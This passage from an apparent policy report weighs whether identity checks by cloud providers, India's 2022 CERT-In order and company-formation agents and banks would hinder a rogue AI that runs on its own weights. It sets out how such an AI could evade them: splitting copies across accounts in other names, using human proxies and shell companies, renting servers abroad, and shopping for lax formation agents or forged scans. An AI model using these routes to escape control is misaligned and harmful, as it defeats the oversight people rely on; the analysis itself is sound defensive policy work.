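| 1 server (8 GPUs) | $14,400 | 8.3 × 10^21 | 198 years | 990 years |
| 10 servers | $144,000 | 8.3 × 10^22 | 20 years | 99 years |
| 1,000 servers | $14.4 million | 8.3 × 10^24 | 72 days | 1 year |

A rogue AI would have paid about $174 million in rent by the time it reached 10^26 operations.

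The gap exists because training a frontier model involves passing an enormous amount of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its weights, while the trained model needs comparatively few operations to answer a request. An AI that already has its weights does not have to repeat the training, so it can work, earn money or do damage on hardware that would have taken centuries to train it.

Egan and Heim confined their scheme to the development of AI systems, but suggested that governments might one day also oversee the compute used to run models. Commerce's training reports are limited more strictly, since a system that only runs would never trigger one, even on a thousand servers. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would likewise have required operators of large computing clusters to identify only those customers who bought enough compute to train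 a very large model.

Counting operations by customer could also miss a rogue AI that spreads its copies across many accounts. A thousand copies, each with its own server and an account in a different name, would together reach 10^26 operations in about a year, but each account would use only about 1/12,000 of that amount per month. Sharing information between providers would probably help less here than against a developer who splits up a training project. The developer wants its chips closely connected, which limits how far it can scatter them, whereas independent copies need hardly any contact with each other and could rent from any provider.

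A threshold could still hinder a rogue AI that tried to train a stronger successor on rented machines, or that grew to a thousand servers under a single name. It would do little about the small rogue systems whose danger is disputed.

### What checking everyone would cost

A threshold low enough to include one eight-GPU server would apply to many ordinary businesses and research groups. It would still miss an agent that runs on a cheap server and buys access to somebody else's model. Providers would have to check every account to reach both kinds of system. Egan and Heim propose a similar lower tier, with light checks on all IaaS customers under the 2021 order and thorough checks above the threshold. Commerce's proposed identity checks resemble this lower tier but would exempt Americans.

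Checking a million new accounts a year at Commerce's figure of $39 each would cost a provider $39 million and take about 330,000 working hours, or full-time work for around 165 people. In the first section's invented example, a check stopped 75 of 100 rogue systems among a million applicants. The provider would spend about $520,000 for each rogue system it stopped. If only ten rogue systems had applied and the check had caught the same proportion, the provider would spend about $5.2 million for each one stopped.

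It would be unfair to count the whole amount as a cost of guarding against rogue AI, because the same checks would also stop some hackers and fraudsters. Software can probably do a simple check for much less than the cost of 20 minutes of an employee's time. But tracing a company's owners through several countries takes far longer than 20 minutes, and Commerce's average may not account for many such cases.

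The burden would also depend on what the customer is buying. $39 is about 0.3 percent of the first month's bill for an eight-GPU server at $14,400 a month, but nearly eight months' revenue from a small server at an assumed $5 a month. Providers might respond by ending free trials and their cheapest plans, which would affect students and hobbyists much more than customers who can spend $14,400 a month. An agent that needed only a small server would also be affected, but it could more easily pay the higher price if it were already spending $24 a day on other things.

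Costs can also grow once a checking regime is established. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022. This suggests how large compliance costs can become, but it is a weak guide to what cloud providers would spend, because banks have much wider duties than Commerce planned for cloud providers.

### Objections and the case in favour

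The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group in Washington, objected to the amount of personal data the rule would require providers to collect. Providers would keep foreign customers' payment details and connection logs for years, even for those not suspected of anything. They would also collect information from Americans to establish that they were exempt. Thieves who stole this data could use it to impersonate customers, and companies have already leaked identity documents collected for other checks.

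The group's legal objection was based on the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which generally bars companies that store or process data for the public from giving customer records to the government unless an exception applies. Officials normally need a subpoena, a court order or a warrant. In the training reports, providers would have had to give Commerce a customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses without any of these. Commerce said it had tried to make the proposal consistent with the country's other legal obligations. It was relying on emergency powers that also came from an act of Congress, so a court might have had to decide which law prevailed.

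This objection is weaker against the identity checks, because providers would keep most customer records and investigators could still obtain them through the usual legal process. A rogue AI that runs without training a model would not trigger a training report, so Commerce could drop those reports and lose little of the rule's value against such an AI.

The hosting industry objected to the whole proposal. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, expected it to harm the privacy and security of users around the world and, ultimately, US national security. Its view should be treated with some caution because its members would have had to pay for the checks. That concern applies less to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), in which the think tank shared the government's goal of keeping foreign attackers off American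 clouds but thought the proposed measures would be ineffective.

Feldgoise and Dohmen, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, supported customer identification as an important step despite its limitations. They advised Commerce to delay the monitoring of AI training until it had persuaded allies to adopt matching rules. Egan and Heim, who also supported the checks, shared the concern about the US acting alone, because customers who valued privacy might move to countries with looser checks. A rogue AI could do the same more easily, since it would have no offices or staff to relocate.

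Commerce argued that investigators need records. By the time they trace an attack to a rented server, the attacker has often moved on, and a foreign reseller may never have recorded who the attacker was. If a rogue AI rented the server, the name on the account would lead at best to a human proxy. Payment and connection records could be more useful, because they could help a provider find related accounts and close them together.

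Some large companies also favoured checks. Egan and Heim note that Microsoft had called for know-your-customer rules for advanced AI before Commerce published its proposal. A large provider can spread compliance costs over more customers than a small competitor can, so its support is weak evidence that the burden would be light for everyone.

### Customer checks in export rules

While the cloud proposal stalled, Commerce began to require customer checks for some chip exports. A rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) covers exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China and Macau. Commerce previously presumed it would refuse applications to export them. It now considers each application individually if the exporter meets conditions that also include independent testing of the chips and a limit on the quantity sold.

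One condition is that the buyer has rigorous know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also list remote users who are located, or whose parent company is headquartered, in any of eight places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The data centre receiving the chips must limit its customers' cloud services to prevent unauthorised access. The limits cover both training and running AI models.

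Because the export rule covers running models, it is closer to the situation of a rogue AI than a training threshold would be. But it is much narrower than the cloud proposal, since it applies only to chips that companies export under these licences. American officials may also find it hard to verify what happens inside a Chinese data centre. The buyer's staff would be looking mainly for people and organisations that US export law restricts, so they would not flag an ordinary name.

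Another export control on cloud services, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, was partly an attempt to restrict China's access to computing power through data centres in third countries, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. In May 2025, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that, once the rule was formally rescinded, no US export control would restrict the sale of IaaS. A year after the announcement, the rule was still formally in effect, as the law firm Pillsbury explained after a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

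Commerce did keep one warning for cloud providers. Kharon, a company that sells compliance data, reports that the department's May 2025 guidance covers cloud services used to train or run AI models for companies based in China. A provider may need a licence if it knows the work is connected to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The guidance gives providers a reason to look into some customers, but no reason to suspect an AI unconnected to those two areas.

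The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to the use of chips over the internet. The Commerce Department could require a licence before a foreign person used certain advanced chips remotely, even if the chips never left the US. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law. It would not directly order providers to identify every customer, but they would need to know which customers were foreign to tell when a licence was required. As with the 2024 proposal, an AI using an American's name would appear to be exempt.

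## India's 2022 order to identify cloud and VPN customers

Since 2022, India has required identity checks on cloud customers, both citizens and foreigners. The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the national agency for cyber incidents, issued the order. It also covers virtual private network (VPN) services, which pass a customer's internet traffic through their servers so that websites receive the service's address instead of the customer's. Several large VPN companies responded by removing their servers from India but continued to serve customers there from abroad.

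CERT-In, like the US Commerce Department, had human criminals in mind. The Indian case is useful mainly because it shows how sellers responded when one country imposed such a rule and its neighbours did not.

### What CERT-In ordered

CERT-In issued its order on 28 April 2022 under section 70B of the Information Technology Act, which lets it give directions to service providers, data centres, companies and anyone else. CERT-In explained in *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) that it acted because providers sometimes lacked, or could not readily produce, the information needed to investigate cyber incidents.

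Four kinds of business have to register their customers: data centres, cloud providers, VPN services, and sellers of virtual private servers, which are rented shares of a physical machine that each work like a separate computer. For every customer they must record:

- validated name
- dates of hire
- IP addresses that the customer receives or uses
- email address, IP address and time at registration
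- purpose of hiring the service
- validated address and contact numbers
- "ownership pattern"

The provider must keep this record for five years after the customer leaves, or longer if another law requires it. The order sets no threshold, so this applies to someone who rents the cheapest virtual server for a month as well as to someone who rents a hall full of GPUs.

CERT-In requires cloud and VPN providers to validate only names, addresses and contact numbers, and does not tell them how. One company could examine a passport while another sent a code to a phone. Providers do not have to check the purpose a customer states. CERT-In's *FAQs on Cyber Security Directions* (2022) explain the last item on the list as the type of customer (an individual, a partnership, a company) with brief details of its key managers, which is less than a search for the beneficial owner. A company whose director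 was a human proxy for a rogue AI could meet this requirement while truthfully naming its director.

Crypto exchanges and companies that hold wallets for customers face more detailed requirements. They must keep know-your-customer and transaction records for five years, and the transaction records must be detailed enough to reconstruct each transfer, including the parties, their IP addresses, the public keys or accounts, and the amount. For these businesses CERT-In does list acceptable documents, which range from a passport to the job card of India's rural employment programme. An AI that held its own keys would not need a wallet company. It would face these checks when it changed coins into ordinary money at an exchange, but could avoid them by paying a host that accepts crypto.

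The order also requires companies to report certain cyber incidents within six hours, keep logs of their computer systems for 180 days and assist CERT-In on request. The reportable incidents include malicious cryptocurrency mining. These duties could matter more than customer registration in cases like ROME's, where the registered customer was genuine and the misuse showed up only in network traffic.

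A provider that disobeyed the order originally risked up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 100,000 rupees (about $1,300 at the time), or both. From 30 November 2023, the maximum fine rose a hundredfold to 10 million rupees (about $120,000) and the prison term stayed the same, according to *Gazette Notifications regarding date of appointment* (2023), a memorandum from MeitY, the electronics and IT ministry. A 2026 law revised penalties across 79 acts, but TaxGuru's *Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Act, 2026* does not list the Information Technology Act among them. At the example price used earlier, one eight-GPU server brings in $120,000 in a little over eight months. A large cloud company could easily pay the fine, so the prison term is probably the stronger deterrent, at least for companies with staff in India.

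### Postponement and official answers

The order was due to take effect in late June 2022, 60 days after CERT-In issued it. On 27 June, CERT-In's *Extension of timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022) gave small and medium-sized firms until 25 September to comply. It also gave all four kinds of provider until that date to start registering validated names, addresses and contact numbers, because the industry had asked for time to set up a way to validate them. Larger providers still had to start registering the other listed details in June.

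By then companies had sent CERT-In many questions, and it had published answers in May, warning that they were not a legal document. The duty to register customers did not cover corporate VPNs, which employees use to reach their employer's network. CERT-In also promised to use the penalties reasonably and only against deliberate non-compliance.

CERT-In's answers about foreign companies were harder to interpret. Asked whether the order applied to foreign firms with Indian customers, it said the order applied to "any entity whatsoever" in the matter of cyber incidents, which leaves some doubt about whether the customer registration rules applied to these firms. A provider with no presence in India still had to name a contact person if it offered services to users there. The order also required companies to keep their logs within Indian jurisdiction. In one answer, CERT-In allowed storage abroad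 as long as the company could produce the logs in a reasonable time, but in the next it said that anyone serving users in India had to keep them in Indian jurisdiction.

### The VPN companies leave

ExpressVPN (2022) announced on 2 June, before any of the duties had begun, that it would remove its servers from India. It said it had built its servers so that they could not keep logs, and doubted that Indian data centres could host them under the new rules. NordVPN and Surfshark also left, and Proton VPN followed in September, shortly before the postponed deadline.

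Customers of the VPN companies that moved their servers out of India lost very little. A VPN company can use an IP address registered as Indian on a machine in another country, because the registration is a database entry that does not determine where the machine is. ExpressVPN offered "virtual" Indian locations run from Singapore and the UK, and told customers to expect minimal difference. It had already operated one of these locations for several years. Proton VPN's *We replaced VPN servers in India to keep your data private* describes a similar arrangement. A person in Mumbai could keep using the same service and appear to websites to be in India, while the server and its operator were both outside the country.

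Moving the servers out of India may have left Indian investigators slightly worse off. Before the order, a court or the police could reach the servers in Indian data centres. Afterwards, investigators had to ask for help from abroad. But servers that keep no logs would have held little useful information in either place.

The companies and the government also disagreed about what the order required. ExpressVPN said it would have to store customers' "usage patterns", which are not among the seven customer details. The separate duty to keep system logs is broader, and CERT-In's examples include VPN and proxy server logs. The customer register alone would not show which websites somebody had visited, but the companies had some reason to fear that the register and the logs together would.

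SnTHostings, a company in Pune that sells hosting, virtual servers and VPN access, asked the Delhi High Court to set aside the duties on logs and customer records. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital-rights group that gave the company legal help, wrote in *Delhi HC issues notice in SnTHosting’s challenge to legality of CERT-In’s Directions* that the order presented it with an "existential crisis". On 28 September 2022 the court told CERT-In to respond. According to MediaNama's *Indian government staunchly defends its rules for VPN providers in Delhi HC* (2022), SnTHostings argued that the duties violated the right to privacy and the right to do business, and that CERT-In had exceeded its powers. The government filed its reply on 8 December. Officials still described the duties as binding in July 2026, so the challenge had evidently not removed them by then.

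### The argument over traceability

In that reply, the government argued that complete online anonymity makes it nearly impossible to identify and arrest offenders, and that only "unscrupulous elements" would hesitate to give basic identity details. The first point has some merit, and resembles the US Commerce Department's argument that investigators need records. The second is weak, because people have ordinary reasons to keep their names out of a database. Activists and whistleblowers who use VPNs to hide from the government have especially good reasons, as Proton's chief executive, Andy Yen, pointed out. Business Today's *Proton VPN gets out of India due to govt's new cybersecurity rules* (2022) quotes him as expecting a chilling effect.

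In response to privacy concerns, CERT-In said it would not collect customer data continuously. It would ask for records case by case, after an incident, and only an officer of at least deputy secretary rank could demand logs. These restrictions are a real limit on routine surveillance, although the order also allows CERT-In to specify information in a format "up to and including near real-time". They do not address the risk of data theft, which critics also raised against the US proposal. SFLC.in, another digital-rights group, pointed out that the order required VPN services to keep categories of personal data they had not previously asked for.

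The Internet Freedom Foundation called for CERT-In to withdraw the order. Global Voices' *India pushes for storage of private data using technology built for anonymity* (2022) reports that the foundation objected to excessive retention, the possibility of mass surveillance and the lack of definitions. CERT-In did not define a cloud service provider, so it is unclear whether a company that sells access to a hosted AI model, without renting out a machine, has to register its customers. If it does, a rogue AI that needs only such access and a small server might face the identity check twice instead of once.

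### What the order achieved by 2026

The Indian Express' *Government looks at stricter rules for VPN providers* (2026) quotes an official, who asked not to be named, as saying that the order had failed to rein in VPN companies because they "simply refused to comply". This is the clearest statement about the order's results, but the official wanted a stronger law and so had a motive to describe the existing powers as a failure. The companies might also argue that leaving was a way of complying. Still, their public withdrawals support the official's description.

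The official's statement was about VPNs. It did not cover whether data centres and cloud companies validate their customers' names, how often their records have helped an investigation, or whether criminals use Indian servers less than they did before 2022. Without figures on those points, nobody can say whether the order worked for compute, the part of it most relevant to a rogue AI.

The government's reasons also shifted. In 2022 it wrote about cyber incidents. In July 2026 the main concern that The Indian Express reported was that people were using VPNs to reach apps and websites the government had blocked. The government had issued over 24,000 blocking orders in 2025, about double the year before. After it temporarily blocked the messaging app Telegram in June 2026, Proton VPN's daily registrations from India rose by more than 120 percent. A manager at Proton published that figure, and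 India then blocked his post and his account. Officials still argued for tracing criminals. In NDTV's *Appoint Compliance Officials*, one spoke of "rampant abuse" of VPNs and said the aim was not to monitor ordinary users. But privacy groups had warned in 2022 that the government might use the rules for other ends, and the new emphasis on blocked content makes that warning more credible.

The new law under discussion would require VPN companies to open an office in India and appoint compliance staff. Local employees could go to jail if the company disobeyed. This would address a weakness of the 2022 order, since the threat of prison has little effect on a company with no staff in the country. It would also give VPN companies another reason to stay out of India. Arora (2026), in *VPN providers could face stricter rules in India, here’s what’s being discussed*, reported that the government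 had not announced a final decision.

Vatsa (2026), in *Will VPNs Be Banned In India?*, explained that India had ordered VPNs to block gambling sites but had not banned them. Antipov (2026), in *За VPN теперь грозит тюрьма*, reported that some districts had banned VPNs for citizens, organisations, internet cafés and providers. In June 2026, CERT-In supplemented its 2022 order with guidelines on threats from AI. These require technology suppliers, including cloud companies, to look for and report security flaws in their products, according to Mondaq's *CERT-In’s New AI-Vulnerability Guidelines*.

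### A buyer with no location

VPN companies could leave India easily because they needed only a modest number of servers there and could do the same work from Singapore. They also had an unusually strong reason to leave, because they sell privacy. A cloud company with a large data centre cannot move it abroad, and it usually knows its customers' names and payment details already, so identity rules for compute would probably drive out fewer sellers than the VPN withdrawals suggest.

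Buyers can still rent servers outside India, but some have reasons not to. An Indian business may need its servers nearby so that its website responds quickly, or may have to keep its data in the country. An AI running on its own weights would have less reason to stay, because it could do most kinds of paid work from any country with a decent connection.

Because a rogue AI can rent servers abroad, one country's rule can add no more to its expenses than the extra cost of moving. In the earlier example, a working account cost $800, so cutting its lifetime from 20 days to five raised the cost of identity from $40 to $160 a day. Suppose India achieved this and other countries did nothing. If a similar server abroad cost $30 a day more than the Indian one did before the rule, the AI would move, and the rule would add $30 a day to its expenses instead of $120. If the foreign server cost the same,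 the rule would add nothing.

A government can try to regulate any company that serves people in the country, even from abroad, as CERT-In's answers suggest and the proposed VPN law would do. This has some force for human customers living in India, because the government can block a disobedient company's website there or threaten its local staff. But an AI may run on a server in one country, connect through a second and hold an account in the name of a human proxy in a third. None of these countries has to be India, and the AI can change any of them. Blocking a foreign host's website in India would inconvenience Indian customers but wouldn't affect a program already running on the host's machines.

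Rules based on where the machines are located are more promising. An Indian data centre has to register whoever rents from it, wherever the customer claims to be, so a rogue AI that wanted to rent its machines would have to give a name. How much that matters depends on how much of the world's server supply the rule covers and how many servers the AI needs.

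## Field tests of identity checks at company-formation agents and banks

A data centre's customer may be a company, which can hold a bank account, sign contracts and own property in its own name. In many countries, a stranger can form one online. If the firm that forms the company never finds out who owns it, later sellers deal with a legally registered customer whose owner is unknown.

Finance has worked on checking customers' identities for far longer than the cloud industry has. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested how well these checks work by writing to thousands of firms in the names of invented customers. Their work is unusually relevant to rogue AI because an AI, like those customers, has no passport to show.

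### How a shell company weakens later checks

A shell company has a legal identity but no real business. Most serve lawful purposes, such as holding shares in other companies. Findley, Nielson and Sharman reported in *Global Shell Games* (2012) that a shell company costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars. The buyer usually goes through a corporate service provider, a firm that files the paperwork and pays the government's fee. The firm may also supply a nominee director, someone who is a director in name only.

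The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, expects every country to ensure that authorities can find a company's beneficial owner. But police powers mostly end at the border, and in 2012 Jersey's was the only company register the researchers knew of that held owners' names, so if the service provider had not asked for identification, probably nobody else had.

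In December 2009, officials in Bangkok searched a plane and found North Korean weapons on their way to Iran. A New Zealand shell company had leased the plane. New Zealand law required the company to name only one director, who could be a nominee. According to Findley, Nielson and Sharman's 2014 book, also called *Global Shell Games*, the people behind the deal were still unknown and at large when the book was published.

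Even after a weak check at formation, the bank can still demand a passport from the company's owner and from whoever will operate the account before opening it. But the bank has to start from what the company tells it, with no independent record to compare against it.

Shell companies also affect the cost of replacing closed accounts. Suppose a shell company costs $1,000. If a cloud provider closes its account and the AI can open another in the same company's name, the price is spread over many accounts. If sellers bar the company itself, the AI has to buy a new company each time it loses an account. That adds $50 a day to its expenses when accounts last 20 days and $500 a day when they last two, slightly more than the identity costs in the first section's example.

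### The emails and the invented customers

The researchers sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 service providers in 182 countries. Nearly half of the providers were in the United States. The researchers found the firms through web searches, since many countries do not license such firms and have no list of them. A peer-reviewed article, *Using Field Experiments in International Relations* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2013), covers 1,264 of the firms.

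All 21 invented customers were consultants who wanted a company to limit their liability, lower their taxes and keep their business confidential. They asked what forming the company would cost and which identity documents they would need. The researchers varied the rest of the email and assigned the versions to firms at random, so that they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording.

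In the low-risk version, the consultant came from one of eight rich countries with little perceived corruption, such as Sweden or New Zealand. In the corruption version, the consultant came from a country such as Uzbekistan and mentioned work in government procurement. In the terrorism version, the consultant was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Other versions kept the low-risk consultant and added a sentence about the identification rule, the penalties for breaking it, or paying extra for confidentiality.

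Two people separately classified every reply. A firm complied fully if it asked for a notarised or certified copy of an official photo identity document, and partially if it accepted something weaker, such as an ordinary scan. It failed to comply if it offered a company without asking for any identification.

The researchers never bought a company in this experiment. Once a firm had explained its requirements, they thanked it and wrote that they no longer needed its services. Some firms might have asked for more later, so the results measure what firms said they would do.

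### What the firms asked for

The firms asked for no identification in 22 percent of their replies and for less than the standard required in about another 26 percent. In a later count by the researchers, firms asked for certified documents in about a quarter of replies and refused the business in slightly more.

The researchers also calculated how many firms a customer would have to approach, on average, to get an offer without identification. They called this the Dodgy Shopping Count:

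Dodgy Shopping Count = 1 ÷ share of all emails that led to such an offer

In the international sample, which included only a few American firms, 8.4 percent of emails led to an offer, or about one in 12. If each email is independent, sending 12 gives a 65 percent chance of at least one offer, and sending 50 gives a 99 percent chance. An AI could send the extra emails with almost no effort.

Tax havens checked identity far better than their reputation suggests. A customer would have to approach an average of 25.2 firms in tax havens before being offered an untraceable company, compared with 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in developed ones. No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered a company without identification. In the separate sample of 1,722 American firms, only ten replies asked for certified documents.

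Findley and colleagues reason that enforcing the rule cannot be very expensive if poorer countries do it better than rich ones. They also found near-perfect compliance in several countries that regulate service providers. This suggests that firms ask for identification when a regulator requires it, which is encouraging for proposals to make cloud companies check their customers. It is less encouraging where customers can buy from foreign providers instead, as with India's order on servers.

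About half the international emails and 77 percent of the American ones got no answer. The researchers then sent the silent firms a harmless question about whether they were still in business, and more than 90 percent ignored that too. Most of the silence therefore had little to do with risk, so it shouldn't be counted as firms turning away suspicious customers.

### Risk signals, rules and money

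The table gives the main results as shares of all emails sent, including those that got no answer.

| Version of the email | Emails | Offered a company without ID | Asked for certified ID | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International: low risk | 1,118 | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| International: corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
| International: terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |
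| International: rule mentioned | 391 | 9.0% | 16.9% | 48.6% |
| International: rule and penalties mentioned | 383 | 7.6% | 15.9% | 49.6% |
| International: extra payment offered | 381 | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |
| US: low risk | 829 | 11.1% | 0.4% | 72.6% |
| US: tax authority mentioned | 553 | 7.6% | 0.4% | 79.9% |

Under the FATF's "risk-based approach", firms should examine risky customers more closely. Firms were about as likely to offer a company without identification to the consultant with the obvious corruption risk as to the low-risk one. They were less likely to ask the corruption-risk consultant for certified documents, mostly because fewer of them replied. Among firms that replied, 33 percent asked the corruption-risk consultant for certified documents, compared with 34 percent for the low-risk one. Firms were less likely to offer a company without identification to the customer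 with the terrorism profile.

Mentioning the rule had no clear effect, which suggests that ignorance of it was not the main problem. Outside the US, mentioning penalties made no significant difference either. Among American firms, however, offers without identification fell from 11.1 to 7.6 percent when the email said that the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, enforced disclosure. The report's summary omits this result and says that mentioning penalties made no difference.

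The American firms mostly reacted by not replying. Few started asking for documents, and among those that answered, the share offering a company without identification fell only from about 41 to 38 percent. Not replying keeps a rogue AI from getting a company as well as refusing does, but it also fails honest customers who would have sent a passport.

Offering extra money reduced how often firms demanded certified documents, from 18.9 to 14.2 percent. It did not significantly change the number of firms willing to sell without any identification, so the evidence that firms can be bribed is weaker than the headline finding implies.

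### The repeat of 2020 and 2021

Governments tightened their ownership rules considerably over the following decade, and the researchers repeated the experiment with about 5,400 emails. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports no improvement. The share of emails that drew an offer without identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent, and the share that drew a demand for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent.

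The comparison is shaky because the second search for firms was more thorough, and some old firms had closed while new ones had opened. The authors call their conclusions tentative. Refusals also rose, from 10.5 to 14.5 percent. If refusals and demands for certified documents both count as stopping an anonymous buyer, the combined share barely changed, from 20.2 to 20.1 percent. Stricter rules may have led some firms to turn customers away instead of checking them.

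The same paper compared firms' behaviour in the first experiment with a score of how strict each country's written laws were in 2010. Firms in countries with stricter laws tended to be more compliant. The paper calls the relationship relatively strong, but the score accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation in behaviour. US firms stood out for complying much less than the country's laws would suggest.

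### The bank experiment

Banks ought to be harder to get past, since they have large compliance departments and regulators can fine them heavily. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed real shell companies and emailed banks around the world to request corporate accounts for them. Some companies came from places associated with corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked harmless. The emails also mentioned different amounts of revenue, to test whether banks would check more profitable customers less strictly.

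Findley, Nielson and Sharman's *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?* describes an experiment that used a dozen companies and more than 15,000 emails to 5,000 banks. The dataset's summary calls banks moderately responsive to risk but describes the effects as small. In their own account of the article, however, the researchers say that banks barely distinguished, if at all, between risky and harmless companies. Promised revenue made no difference.

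Banks' indifference to revenue is hard to explain if they weigh profit against the risk of a fine. Findley and colleagues think banks may instead follow routines, handling each enquiry by the same script whoever sends it. Senior officials at the FATF have made similar complaints. The researchers quote David Lewis, then its executive secretary, as saying in 2019 that preventive measures at banks had "a 100% failure rate" and too often became a box-ticking exercise.

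A script can still stop an AI. If it requires a certified passport from everyone, an AI without one fails however harmless it looks. But a bank that follows a script will have trouble noticing an odd customer whose papers are in order. It is unclear how often banks would have opened an account without proper identification, because the 2022 paper combines banks with formation agents and gives the share of such offers as 4 percent in its text but 7.3 percent in its table.

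The bank experiment also ended before any account was in use, so it did not test payment monitoring. That monitoring would give a bank its best chance of noticing a company that never paid a salary and bought only server time.

### Ownership registers and the American retreat

A bank or cloud company could check a customer's answers against a government register of beneficial owners. The UK and the European Union promoted such registers in the 2010s. The early ones relied on companies to tell the truth, and Findley and colleagues found that the British register listed one owner as Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven.

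Global Anticorruption Blog's *For Whose Benefit?* (2021) argues that self-reporting is ineffective, particularly without serious penalties, and that the registrar or a regulated firm has to verify the entries. Open Ownership's *Sufficiently detailed beneficial ownership information* describes verification as the checks needed for reasonable confidence that an entry matches the company's real ownership. Even an accurate entry would not reveal a rogue AI behind a human proxy who really owned the shares.

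The UK has since begun to require proof of identity under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. The requirement has applied to new directors and people with significant control since November 2025, and is being extended to existing ones over a year. Britain's Overseas Territories, which include several of the tax havens that did well in the experiment, are more cautious about giving access to ownership data. Transparency International UK's *Unlocking ownership data* explains that in November 2024, the territories without public registers promised access to people with a legitimate interest. Privacy is the main reason for such limits. In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down a rule that had opened ownership data to the general public.

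The US, by contrast, has dropped most of its ownership reporting requirements. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in early 2021, required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury's financial-crime bureau. In March 2025, FinCEN (2025) removed the requirement for American companies and American owners. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the US still had to report. The change exempted more than 99.9 percent of the entities previously covered, according to a calculation in Mayer Brown's *End of the Road* (2025).

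The Treasury made the exemption final on 11 August 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule* (2026). Foreign companies no longer have to report their American owners either. Opponents of the law had objected to the paperwork, the steep penalties and the risk to the data, and some wanted FinCEN to delete what American companies had already filed. Some of these objections are reasonable, but the exemption covers companies in the United States, where formation agents asked for proper identification least often.

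This would also weaken the cloud rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024, because providers would have no federal record of American companies' owners to check a customer's answers against. The exemption did not remove American banks' separate duty to ask company customers who owns them.

FinCEN has also dropped a plan to require new paperwork for transfers above $3,000 or $10,000 involving crypto wallets whose holders keep their own keys, the kind a rogue AI would most likely use. PolicyRisk's *US companies skip owner reports, foreigners get deadline extension* (2026) reports that the withdrawal took effect on 6 October 2026.

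### What the rules achieve and cost

In the harshest well-known estimate, Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), anti-money-laundering rules affect less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances, and compliance costs are more than a hundred times the money recovered from criminals. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that governments seize or freeze around 0.2 percent of laundered money.

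Both estimates depend on guesses about the total amount of criminal money, which nobody can observe directly. A more basic problem is that seizures do not measure deterrence. Suppose criminals in some country would earn $100 billion a year without any checks. The checks make some crimes so hard to profit from that earnings fall to $80 billion, and police seize $80 million of that. The seizure rate is 0.1 percent, even though the checks cut criminal earnings by a fifth. The rate would also have been 0.1 percent if the checks had deterred nobody and police had seized $100 million.

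Findley and colleagues similarly point out that totals of seized money are a poor measure of undetected violations. Their experiments don't measure crime either, but they do measure how often firms ask customers to identify themselves, which the rest of the system depends on. The results give little reason to assume that deterrence is large.

Fear of prison may deter a human launderer or a human proxy, but there is no reason to expect it to deter a rogue AI. Identity checks could still delay the AI or raise its costs, and seizure statistics would not measure either effect.

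Egan and Heim's cost figure of $40.7 billion for American institutions in 2022 covers only what the institutions spend, but customers also lose services. Large banks have closed thousands of correspondent accounts, through which banks in different countries pay each other, and smaller economies have suffered most. *International Institutions and Spillover Effects* argues that these closures, which it attributes partly to the rules against illicit finance, have harmed trade. If cloud providers faced heavy penalties for serving the wrong customer, some might stop serving whole countries because that is cheaper than checking each applicant there.

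### AI-generated documents and faces

The experiments measured whether firms asked for identification, but not whether they would detect a forgery, because the researchers never sent any documents. Forgery matters most where a firm accepts an ordinary scan. In the second round, 10 percent of emails led to an offer that required no identification, and another 9.1 percent led to a request for uncertified identification. If every firm in the second group accepted a forged scan, a customer would need to approach about five firms instead of ten. Some of those firms would presumably notice the forgery, so the number would be higher than five.

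FinCEN warned in November 2024 that banks had been filing more reports of suspected deepfakes (AI-generated images or recordings of people) since 2023. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in April 2025 that deepfake attacks had grown twentyfold in three years. Both statements cover attempted or suspected fraud of several kinds, and neither gives the share of false applicants who obtained an account.

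Growth on that scale would still matter if banks kept catching the same share of forgeries. A hypothetical bank that receives 1,000 forged applications a year and catches 95 percent lets 50 through. If it received 20,000 and caught the same share, it would let 1,000 through, and it would have to catch 99.75 percent to get back to 50.

### An applicant without a body

The company-formation results apply fairly directly to an AI. The invented consultants communicated only by email and could not have produced a genuine passport, yet in roughly one reply in five the firm was still willing to sell them a company. An AI could write the same emails. It would also have no reason to mention Uzbek procurement or a Saudi charity, so even a firm alert to risk would see an ordinary customer.

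The researchers stopped before signing legal documents in a false name, which would have been a crime. That is a fairly good reason for most people to stop, but an AI might continue. It would still have to pay for the company, and a payment in somebody's name gives the firm and the police another lead.

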